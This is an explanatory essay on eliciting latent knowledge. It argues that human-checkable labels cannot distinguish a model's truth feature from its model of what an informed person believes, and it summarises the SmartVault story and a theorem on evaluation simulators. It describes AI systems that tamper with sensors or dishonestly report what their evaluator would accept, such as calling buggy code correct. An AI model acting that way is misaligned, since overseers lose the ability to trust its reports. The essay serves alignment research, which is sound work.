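# Why human-checkable labels cannot separate a truth feature from a model of informed human belief

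## What are a truth feature and a human-belief feature?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Since about 2022, researchers have found that they can often tell whether a statement is true from the numbers the network computes while processing it, sometimes even when the network's own answer is wrong. This raised the hope that people might one day read a model's internal state, instead of its replies, to learn what it has computed about questions they cannot answer themselves.

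Two different internal quantities could explain the finding. A truth feature (T) represents the model's own best estimate of whether a statement is true. A human-belief feature (B) represents the model's estimate of whether some specified human would believe the statement. Well-informed people mostly believe true things about matters they can check, so T and B usually agree there. They differ where the person is ignorant or mistaken, so anyone who hopes to learn something new from a model needs T.

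### Activations, features and probes

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, the list has 4,096 entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a feature as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the input has the property that the feature represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known example to work from 2013 on the vectors that networks assign to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same step through the space leads from each male word to its female counterpart.

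A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a feature out of the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "true" and a negative total means "false". To fit a probe, a researcher collects statements whose truth value is known, records the activations for each, and adjusts the probe's weights until the totals match the labels, leaving the model unchanged.

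Suppose a model had only three activations per statement, and T and B lay along the directions in this table. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Activations | Total along T (1, −1, 1) | Total along B (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats are mammals" | (2, 1, 3) | 4 | 5 |
| "22 + 59 = 237" | (−1, 2, 0) | −3 | −1 |
| A claim that experts accept and the model has worked out to be false | (1, 3, 1) | −1 | 2 |

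For "Cats are mammals", the total along T is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. Both sets of weights classify the cat statement and the sum correctly, so a researcher who fit a probe to only those two statements could get either set. The two sets give different results only on the claim that the experts get wrong.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak hypothesis that they represent some features this way. The strong hypothesis is false, since the days of the week lie on a circle in some models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The distinction between T and B does not depend on that picture, because they could be curved or spread over many directions and still be two different quantities.

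A probe's success also doesn't show that the model organises its representation around the probed property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed on a property that accounts for only a small share of the variation in the activations. The network may also represent a related property instead of the one the researcher has in mind. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers probed a network trained on records of Othello games. Their probes told white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they probed for "my stone" against "your stone" instead. The middling score revealed the mistake in that case, but a researcher would get no such warning with T and B, because a probe for either one scores well on any question whose answer people can check.

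### Why a text predictor has reason to track both

If a language model develops a truth feature, it does so in training, because the feature lowers the error in predicting text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that this could happen because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and likewise for false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. Ravfogel and colleagues checked for this clustering in a corpus of news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned had really happened. The probability that two mentions in the same article were both certainly false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. Only about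 2% of mentions were false, so the clustering gives a model only a modest opportunity to improve its predictions.

They then built a miniature world in which the gain can be calculated. Each training example contains two facts, such as France's capital with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct; otherwise both are random draws from a large set of A attributes. A network that ignores whether the opening fact was correct has to hedge on the other one, and its average prediction error, in bits, is close to

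H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A, where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

A network that represents whether the opening fact was correct has a loss of only (1 − ρ) log₂ A. This is lower by H(ρ) than the loss of a network that doesn't, a difference of one bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 of a bit when 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on such data. The transformers quickly memorised the individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false examples along a direction.

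As Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, "truth" in this account means only agreement with the majority of the training data. In their miniature world, the correct attribute is the frequent one. But what most texts assert is an equally fair proxy for what is true and what people believe, so the mechanism explains why some truth-like feature should form but not whether that feature is T or B.

The reason to track belief is more direct, since people wrote the text, and they wrote what they believed or what they wanted others to believe. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas treats text prediction as inference about an author, whose beliefs and goals the model has to estimate to predict what comes next. A physician writing in 1700 will recommend bleeding whether or not it helps the patient, so a network that predicted his next sentence from medical truth would predict badly.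 For the same reason, Burns, Ye and colleagues warn in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model that imitates human text may learn to output common misconceptions.

Some evidence suggests that networks represent truth and human belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates statements people in an earlier era believed from statements they thought were false. The probe's direction is nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe. This result is only suggestive, because even random directions are nearly at right angles in spaces with thousands of dimensions, as Lee and colleagues note in a different context.

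### The SmartVault

The problem of telling T from B is best known from a story about a diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The story is set in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators and run by an AI system. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. Humans judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

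Many action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on the pedestal when the room is empty. The humans would see what looks like the diamond and approve. But the predictor must have represented the tampering to predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting such knowledge out of the predictor "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

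"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts with the obvious method, which is to add a second output to the predictor. This output, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The method trains the reporter on situations that humans fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI is in control and its attempts at tampering are easy to see. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in situations humans don't understand.

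Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the position of the diamond and answers "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The *human simulator* works out what a human would conclude from the footage and the list of actions alone, and reports that conclusion. In the training situations the human's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of them training would find. After a skilful theft, however, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

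ARC's report assumes, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net (a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them). ARC acknowledges that no real network is this neat. It wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible way to fail is enough to reject a method.

The direct translator reads the feature T and the human simulator reads the feature B, which is what a human would believe after watching this footage and seeing these actions. In the SmartVault, the predictor models camera footage, so a reporter would have to learn to simulate a human itself, and training might favour the direct translator because it is simpler. A language model, however, learns from human text and may already compute what a person would believe. If it does, a probe can read B as easily as T.

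### Burns's plan of December 2022

Collin Burns, then at UC Berkeley, took an empirical approach that relied on regularities networks happen to have, without a worst-case guarantee. He and his colleagues published Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for truth-like directions without using labels. For each yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS records the model's activations for the question paired with the answer "Yes" and again with the answer "No". It then searches for a probe that gives the two versions opposite, confident values, because exactly one of them is true. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Later work, including *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), found that CCS tends to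 pick up whatever feature is most prominent.

The same month, Burns explained why he wanted such a search. He was thinking of a future model, "GPT-n", that predicts human text and is far more capable than any person. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", while GPT-n would also represent its own estimate of what is true.

Burns gave an argument for the second half of that guess. Suppose GPT-n is given a series of very hard questions, each with its correct answer, and then one more question. If it has the relevant knowledge, it should continue the pattern with a correct answer, which requires it to represent that the earlier answers were true. A model of human opinion would not be enough, because no human could have answered the questions. A sceptic can reply that ordinary training text contains few such series, and that for ordinary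 text it may be enough to track what generally accurate authors would write. Burns granted that this was likely right in many settings. He was about 75 to 80% confident that GPT-n would represent the truth of such inputs, or that people could easily modify it so that it did, and most of that confidence rested on the possibility of modification.

Burns expected GPT-n to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. When the model processes an arbitrary claim, it may be useful to represent whether the claim is true and whether a human would believe it, but probably not whether Bill Gates would. A label-free search should then be able to list all the candidates by finding one truth-like feature, searching for another that does not correlate with it, and repeating until no more turn up. If T is among them, the remaining step is to identify it, and Burns measured the difficulty of that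 step in bits.

Here, a bit is the answer to a yes/no question that halves the number of remaining candidates, so picking one out of eight takes three bits, and picking one out of n takes log₂ n. If T and B are the only candidates, one bit is enough. Burns said he usually imagined between one and three bits remaining, or two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different, and that narrowing the list this far might be almost the whole problem. Others doubt that the list would be so short. Fabien Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), reports at least twenty mutually orthogonal probes of similar accuracy.

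An answer provides a full bit of information only when half of the candidates predict "yes" and the other half "no". For example, the CCS search cannot distinguish a probe that marks every statement correctly from its mirror image, which marks every true statement false and every false one true, because both give confident, opposite values to a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues kept whichever of the two scored better on the test questions. As Roger points out, that takes one bit of information from the test labels. The label on any one question provides this bit, because the two probes disagree about every question.

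Burns wanted to specify the last bits of his plan through further properties that need no human labels. For instance, on questions no human can answer, B should stay near fifty-fifty while T remains confident. He did not expect human oversight to help much with this step. He later co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), which also avoids human labels by fine-tuning a model on labels it generates itself.

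Labels are still the natural thing to try. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used a label-free search to find the prominent features of a hard task and labels from an easier task to rule out the wrong ones. This combination sometimes did better than the other approaches, but not reliably. The competing features in their datasets included extra punctuation, verb tense, political leaning, and a character in the prompt who endorses one of the solutions. They list human beliefs as another feature that might be more prominent than truth, but they did not test whether their method could distinguish truth from the beliefs of a well-informed person.

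T and B are the two remaining candidates, so one more bit of information is enough to choose between them. People can confidently answer many yes/no questions. Can a small set of those answers, used as trusted true/false labels, supply that bit?

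## Why do trusted labels carry no evidence between them?

A label can help a researcher choose between two candidates only if the candidates predict different labels. T and B predict the same label on every question that people can confidently answer, so no number of these labels can help the researcher choose between them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical example of a model that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they give different answers on code whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

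### The argument in six premises

Let L be the set of labelable questions, those to which the available human labelers can give a trusted label. For a question x in L, let y(x) be that label, T(x) the answer given by the truth feature, and B(x) the answer given by the model of informed human belief.

1. Every label the researcher has is for a question in L.
2. The labels on L are correct.
3. The labeler believes the labels she gives.
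4. The model's own best estimate is correct on L, so T(x) = y(x).
5. The model correctly predicts what the labeler believes on L, so B(x) = y(x).
6. A label favours one candidate over another only as far as the first gave that label a higher probability.

Premises 2 to 5 imply that T(x) = B(x) = y(x) for every question in L. By premises 1 and 6, no label the researcher has can be evidence for one candidate over the other.

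Premise 1 follows from what a trusted label is, since nobody can confidently label a question they cannot answer. It would fail if labels came from something other than the labeler's own judgment, such as an event that later settles the question. Premise 3 is also nearly true by definition, though it fails for a labeler who copies from an answer key she doesn't believe. Premises 2, 4 and 5 are claims about actual people and models, and they may be false.

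Premise 6 is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For labels y₁ to yₙ it gives

P(T | labels) / P(B | labels) = P(T) / P(B) × [P(y₁|T) / P(y₁|B)] × … × [P(yₙ|T) / P(yₙ|B)].

The left side is the odds of T against B after the researcher has seen the labels, and P(T) / P(B) is the odds she started with. P(y₁|T) is the probability that candidate T assigns to the first label, and each bracket compares the two candidates on one label. If both predict every label with certainty, every bracket is 1/1, so a researcher who started out thinking T three times as likely as B still thinks so after a thousand labels.

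The base-2 logarithm of a bracket is the number of deciding bits that the label provides. Each bracket here is 1, so each label provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a thousand labels together also provide 0. Multiplying the brackets assumes that the labels are independent once the candidate is fixed, but the result doesn't depend on this assumption. T and B predict the same answers throughout L, so they give the same probability to the whole set of labels even if the labels are not independent.

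The same conclusion follows without probabilities. Suppose a label-free search has returned two probes, R1 and R2, and the researcher knows that one reads T and the other reads B. Both match all her labels. Her records would be the same whichever probe read T, so she can't use them to tell which one does.

Testing the probes on held-out labels doesn't tell them apart either. This does catch a probe that has merely memorised its training examples, but the held-out labels also come from L, and both probes get all of them right. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It concludes that, without further assumptions, a test on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose the model that will do best on unfamiliar data. The paper takes underspecification, where many models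 fit the available data equally well but differ on new cases, as a sign that the designer needs more information about the task.

### Eight candidates and four labels

Labels can still rule out many other candidates. Canavan and colleagues tested several methods on political claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each claim had a rating for accuracy and a rating for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated. Most of the methods picked up the stance even when the prompt asked about accuracy. A few labels would reveal that mistake. A feature that is unrelated to accuracy and marks half of all claims "true" has a one in two chance of matching any given label, so it has about a one in a thousand chance of matching ten in a row.

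The table below shows an invented example with eight candidates, the upper end of the range that Burns usually imagined. Besides T and B, they are:

- what most people believe ("popular")
- whether the statement is pleasant
- whether it favours the political left
- whether it is in the present tense
- whether it is free of negation ("affirmative")
- the mirror image of T, which reverses all of T's answers

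Each cell shows whether the candidate marks the statement true. The first four statements are in L. Nobody can check the last two, so the table uses stipulated values for what the model has worked out about them.

| Statement | Label | T | B | Popular | Pleasant | Left | Present | Affirmative | Mirror of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Factory machines killed children in Victorian Britain. | true | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
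| 2. Collective farming spared the Soviet Union from famine. | false | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3. People use only ten per cent of their brains. | false | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon. | true | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 5. This program, which experts have checked, is secure. | none | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
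| 6. Microbes live beneath the surface of Mars. | none | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The first label rules out pleasantness, the present tense and the mirror image, which all mark a true statement false. Five candidates are left. The second rules out political leaning and affirmative wording, leaving three. The third rules out popular belief, because most people accept the claim about brains and a well-informed person doesn't. Only T and B are left, and neither the fourth label nor any further label from L rules out either of them.

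The labels have supplied two of the three bits needed to pick out T. If the researcher began by giving each candidate a probability of one in eight, she now gives T a probability of one in two. The probability of B has risen by the same amount, because T and B both gained only at the expense of the six candidates that the labels ruled out. The rise is therefore not evidence that she has found the truth feature rather than B.

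A label for statement 5 or 6 would distinguish the two remaining candidates. The researcher can see that they disagree about the program, but she doesn't know whether it is secure. If she did, an equally well-informed labeler would know too, and the statement would belong in the upper part of the table. Not every label on a hard question would be enough, since T and B may agree on many questions that nobody can check.

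### Graded readouts

Real probes usually give a degree of confidence rather than a plain yes or no. The probes in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* turn a weighted sum of the activations into a number strictly between 0 and 1. Two such probes may classify every question in L correctly and still differ in confidence.

Suppose that T gives the correct label a probability of 0.97 every time and B gives it 0.95. Each label then provides

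log₂(0.97 / 0.95) ≈ 0.03 bits

in favour of T. A thousand labels provide about 30 bits, which multiplies the odds by roughly a billion. On its face, this contradicts the claim that labels carry no evidence.

The 30 bits are real, but they only measure which readout predicts the labels better. A third readout could give every correct label on L a probability of 0.99 and answer at random everywhere else. It would beat T by about 29 bits over the same thousand labels, but it would be useless on the questions that nobody can check. The calculation uses only the probabilities that the readouts gave to labels in L, so their behaviour outside L does not affect the result.

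The researcher also can't tell in advance whether T or B should predict the labels more confidently. B might be less confident, because a prediction of someone's answer has to allow for the chance of a mistake. Or B might be more confident, because it models the person who wrote the labels. For example, the model may represent "Tomatoes are vegetables" as borderline and still predict the labeler's answer with near certainty. If there were many such statements, B would predict the labels more confidently overall. A researcher who knows only that R1 predicts the labels more confidently than R2 needs a further argument to conclude that R1 is T.

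The gap may also come from the scale of the probe's weights. In the usual design, a weighted total of 2.94 gives a probability of 0.95, and a total of 3.48 gives 0.97. Multiplying B's weights by 1.18 raises the first total to the second and removes the 30-bit gap. This doesn't move any statement, inside or outside L, across a probability of 0.5. A single rescaling won't always remove the whole gap, since a probe's confidence can vary from question to question, but any remaining gap still concerns only questions in L.

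One label for a statement on which T and B disagree would provide far more evidence. If T gave the correct label for statement 5 a probability of 0.9 and B gave it 0.1, that label would provide log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, in favor of T. It would take more than a hundred of the easy labels to provide as much.

### What exact zero requires

The evidence is exactly zero if the labels are correct, the model knows the answers on L, and the model accurately predicts what the labeler believes there. Each of these conditions can fail.

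If the labeler sincerely believes something false, her label matches B and contradicts T, so mistakes in the labels count as evidence for B.

The model may also be wrong about a question that the labeler can answer. Often this affects T and B equally. A model that cannot add two large numbers will also be bad at predicting what a person with a calculator would believe about the sum. If both features give the correct label a probability of 0.2, the ratio is still 1 and the label still provides no evidence. For labels to carry no evidence, T and B only need to give each label the same probability, even if their predictions are wrong. The probabilities differ when the model has reached a wrong conclusion but has also learned what experts think. Then B predicts the label and T doesn't, so a correct label is evidence against the truth feature.

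Finally, B may describe the wrong person. If the labeler is a specialist but B describes a layperson, B will predict that she accepts the claim about brains, and when she labels it false, her label will favour T over B. That label rules out only a belief feature that describes someone else, as the third label in the table ruled out popular belief. If the model also has a feature for what this specialist believes, that feature matches her labels as well as T does.

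With real people and real models, the total will rarely be exactly zero. Some labels will favour T and others B, depending on who got which easy question wrong. A large total in either direction would not show which readout to trust on a question the labeler could not have answered.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The argument shows that trusted labels do not distinguish T from B. It does not imply that training on such labels will produce B, or that nobody can find T, although these stronger claims often accompany it.

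When two solutions fit the labels equally well, the choice between them depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions for reasons other than their fit to the data. Christiano and colleagues describe the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator this way. Friedl and colleagues similarly conclude from their formal result only that training "may" produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

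The bias could favor either honest answering or predicting what people would say. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers an AI system that learns to do a task and also to answer questions, with training answers only for questions that people can answer reliably. The system may naturally learn to answer honestly if there is a simple way to translate its model of the world into words. But if its task already involves predicting people, it could reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas it might have to learn the translation from scratch.

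*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that, with perfect labels, "just figure out the answer" is simpler to learn than "predict what humans think", because predicting a person's answer requires reasoning as they do and then attributing the conclusion to them. But the post also concludes that when a reporter works out answers by itself and has practised only on questions people can answer, nothing in its training pushes it to become capable of answering harder ones. The human simulator is one reporter with this limit, and many others reason somewhat differently but still answer every human-level question correctly. So when a reporter has to be trained from scratch, the labels may fit many more than two candidates.

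A probe on a language model is different because T and B may both already be present in the activations, so the probe could track either one. Suppose T shifts the activations by 2 along one direction, forwards for "true" and backwards for "false", and B shifts them by 3 along a perpendicular direction. Every true statement in L is then at (2, 3) and every false one at (−2, −3). Many sets of weights separate these two points. A common fitting method uses the weights that leave the widest gap between them, which here are proportional to (2, 3).

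The resulting probe reads a mixture of both features. A false statement that well-informed people believe sits at (−2, 3), which gives a total of 2 × (−2) + 3 × 3 = 5, so the probe follows B and marks it true. If the sizes of the two shifts were reversed, the probe would follow T and mark it false, even though the labels would be identical. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* raises the same issue for label-free probes. Which probe a search finds depends on inductive biases, which may vary with the prompt, the model and the optimisation method, and according to the paper there is no known robust argument that these biases will favour knowledge.

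The argument gives even less support to the claim that nobody can find T, because it concerns only one kind of evidence and a researcher may have others. The probe in the calculation follows T whenever T is the larger feature. If a theory of how networks learn predicted that T would be larger, the researcher would have a reason to trust the probe that was independent of the labels. Burns's proposal to look for the feature that stays confident where people would be unsure doesn't use labels either. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw little reason to think the problem was insurmountable. They devoted much of their report to changes in training that might favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well.

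## Has the argument been proved?

Friedl and colleagues have proved a version of the argument for AI agents that learn from feedback on their answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) shows that such training, even if all the feedback is correct, may produce an agent that reports what its evaluator believes instead of what the agent has worked out. The proof doesn't concern probes or activations, and it covers fewer training methods than the title suggests.

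### Causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues state the problem using causal influence diagrams, in which each variable is a node with arrows to the variables it directly affects. Chance variables describe the environment, a decision variable stands for the agent's choice, and a utility variable stands for its reward.

Suppose an AI weather reporter looks at a satellite image and announces whether it is raining in a distant town. The rain (Y) and the image (X) are chance variables, the announcement (D) is the decision, and the reward (U) is the utility. In the diagram, arrows run from the rain to the image and from the image to the announcement. The reward depends on both the rain and the announcement. The diagram also includes probabilities, such as the chance of a grey image when it is raining. The reporter's policy adds the probability of each announcement given the image.

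A variable is observable if the developers can see its value and latent if they can't. If the town has a rain gauge, the developers can reward correct announcements. Without one, the rain is latent, and they can't base the reward directly on it, even if the reporter can infer the rain from the image. In the paper's terms, a solution to ELK is a training strategy for producing a capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about latent variables.

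The developers can also change how a variable comes about, for instance by moving the reporter to a desert where rain is rare. Each change produces a new distribution. The paper defines an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every distribution, so the definition covers what the agent would do in situations that never came up in training.

### When honest answers are true

An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues therefore use two diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the agent's model of it. An agent's "belief" is a probability in its own model.

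A football referee can make an honest call that is false. One referee relies on linesmen who judge offside correctly 99% of the time, and he follows them on one of their mistakes. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he overrules them because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes. His call is false because his model of the world is wrong.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. The agent must have enough information to identify the correct answer, which rules out the referee with fallible linesmen, and must be capable enough, which rules out the suspicious referee.

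The paper measures capability by regret, the expected reward that an agent gives up compared with the best possible policy. It relies on a result by two of its authors, Richens and Everitt. They proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent with low regret across a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it.

A small example shows how choices can reveal a model. Suppose the weather reporter has no image and earns 1 for a correct announcement. With probability q, somebody makes it rain; otherwise the weather takes its natural course, with a probability r of rain. The total chance of rain is

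q + (1 − q)r.

The best announcement switches from "dry" to "rain" when this total passes one half. If the reporter switches at q = 3/8, it is acting as if r = 0.2, because 3/8 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 1/2. A reporter that switches at the right point must therefore be acting on the right value of r. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points determine the whole causal diagram and its probabilities, for every variable that affects the reward.

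The proof of Theorem 4.1 then takes two more steps. If the agent has enough information, the true answer has probability 1 in the real environment, given what the agent observes. The agent's model gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − cδ, where δ is the bound on its regret and c is a constant that depends on the environment. Once cδ is below 1/2, the true answer is the agent's best guess, so an honest answer is also truthful. If c were 10, any regret bound below 0.05 would be enough. The constant is larger when more variables influence the answer or when those variables can take more values.

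Theorem 4.1 inherits several restrictions from Richens and Everitt. Some change in the environment must change the best policy, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning anything about the environment. The agent's decision must not change the environment in a way that affects the reward. This allows classification but excludes, for example, an adviser whose answers change what its users do next. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities, for example when a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

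### Different goals with the same training record

In Theorem 4.1, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's utility function is known. In practice, training has to instil a goal, and the agent may acquire a different goal from the one the developers rewarded. The theorem therefore does not show that developers only need to reward true answers and train a sufficiently capable agent.

Friedl and colleagues say that a training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The weather reporter's goal, for example, might be either to announce whether it is raining or to announce whether the rain gauge registers rain. If every gauge in training works, the same policy is best for both goals. In a town with a broken gauge, the two goals require different announcements.

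Lemma 1 compares the developers' goal U with an alternative Ũ. It assumes that the two are ambiguous in training but that, on some other distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. An agent that has a correct model of the world and pursues Ũ everywhere will have policies that are optimal for Ũ in training, and because of the ambiguity these are also optimal for U. The paper calls such an agent *robustly capable* on the training distributions. A strategy that might output any robustly capable agent might therefore output this one, which will do very badly by U on the other distribution.

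Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can cause a similar problem even when its goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows how well two treatments work on its current patients. They construct two causal models under which treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of these patients and treatment 1 for 60%. But the models give different success rates if another drug holds everyone's blood pressure at a certain level: 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1 under one model, and 80% and 40% under the other. Someone who has only watched the AI treat its current patients can't tell which treatment it would choose in that case. In Lemma 1, by contrast, the agent's model of the world can be perfect and the uncertainty is about its goal.

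Economists have ways of getting honest reports from people, but these take people's goals as given. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the bidder already wants the object. Friedl and colleagues point out that a solution to ELK has to shape the agent's goal itself, so that the agent still answers honestly when no reward depends on the answer.

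### Adding the evaluator

The paper applies Lemma 1 to ELK by adding a variable E for the evaluator's verdict. In the code-correctness example, Y is whether a program is correct, D is the agent's answer, and E is the engineer's best guess about whether it is correct. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the engineer's guess and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that reports what the evaluator believes. This generalises ARC's human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a committee or another AI system.

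Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's information supports one best guess about the truth and a different best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of timing bug. The agent sees a program with such a bug and gives it a 10% chance of being correct, but a 95% chance of passing the engineer's review. Answering "correct" has an expected reward of 0.95 and answering "incorrect" has 0.05, so an agent that maximises reward will answer "correct". If the engineer instead presses the wrong button at random one time in twenty, the agent's best guess about the truth is still its best guess about the verdict, and honesty remains optimal.

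Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The calculation alone doesn't establish dishonesty, because an agent with a poor model might sincerely believe that the program is correct. The proof rules this out by using Theorem 4.1, under which capable agents have accurate models. Theorem 5.1 is therefore subject to the same restrictions as Theorem 4.1, and it applies only to agents that perform well across many changes to their environment, beyond those in their training data.

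Developers might respond by telling the model how reliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small language model that judged whether a user's answers to one-digit sums were correct. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Accepting a wrong answer brought the higher reward when the evaluator was in the more suggestible half of the range. Each prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility.

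After training, Harris and colleagues told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level of suggestibility it had never seen in training. The model's false-positive rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree. The method also depends on how the model generalises to an unfamiliar evaluator, and people could easily check the result in this experiment.

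Theorem 5.2 covers feedback that is perfect in training. It assumes that:

- the reward follows the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make one on some other distribution;
- the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

The strategy may then output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

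The appendix defines "no mistakes" as a condition on best guesses. For every training distribution, Y and E must have the same most probable value given the agent's information. This is close to the earlier assumption that T and B agree on every labelable question. It is slightly weaker than requiring a perfect evaluator, since occasional random errors don't change which verdict is most probable.

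The proof compares a utility function that rewards the most probable true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both have the same optimal policies in training, so the environment is ambiguous between them. On a distribution where the evaluator is wrong, such as one containing code with subtle flaws, the two functions reward opposite answers. The conclusion then follows from Lemma 1.

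This proof covers one step only briefly. Lemma 1 needs a distribution on which the simulator does very badly, but if the evaluator makes only one rare mistake, the simulator's average performance would drop only slightly. The step works if some distribution makes that mistake common, for instance one made up mostly of programs with the flaw that the engineer overlooks.

### How much the theorem rules out

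The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the simulator, so it applies equally to a training strategy that would produce it once in a million runs and to one that would produce it nearly every time.

The assumption of indifference already contains much of this conclusion. In the appendix, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. If a strategy might output any robustly capable agent, and the simulator is one of them, it might output the simulator. The proof adds that correct feedback doesn't exclude the simulator from the robustly capable agents.

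Harris and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. Their formal theorem is narrower. It doesn't cover a strategy if developers know that its inductive bias favours honest agents, for example because those agents are simpler or faster. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, though the honest agent may not be the simpler one.

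Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. They call this assumption overly optimistic, but it helps the developers, so it doesn't weaken an impossibility result. If correct feedback from an evaluator with a perfect model can't guarantee honesty, neither can feedback from someone who understands the world less well. The restrictions on Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 don't limit Theorem 5.2 either, because its proof only requires that one agent pursuing the wrong goal exists, and such an agent exists without those restrictions.

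The assumption that the agent and the developers use the same variables matters more. If an advanced system modeled the world with different variables, a human question might not correspond to any of them. It would then be unclear what an honest answer was, so neither the theorem nor a proposed solution would have a definite meaning.

The theorem doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply yet, though a forum post, *structural proxies*, makes the same argument informally.

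### From trained agents to features

The theorem is about choosing between agents, whereas the researcher in the previous section had to choose between probes. The two problems correspond as follows.

| Theorem 5.2 | Choosing a probe |
|---|---|
| Training distributions | Labelable questions |
| Evaluator's verdicts in training | Trusted labels |
| Honest agent | Probe that reads T |
| Evaluation simulator | Probe that reads B |
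| Optimal on every training distribution | Matches every trusted label |
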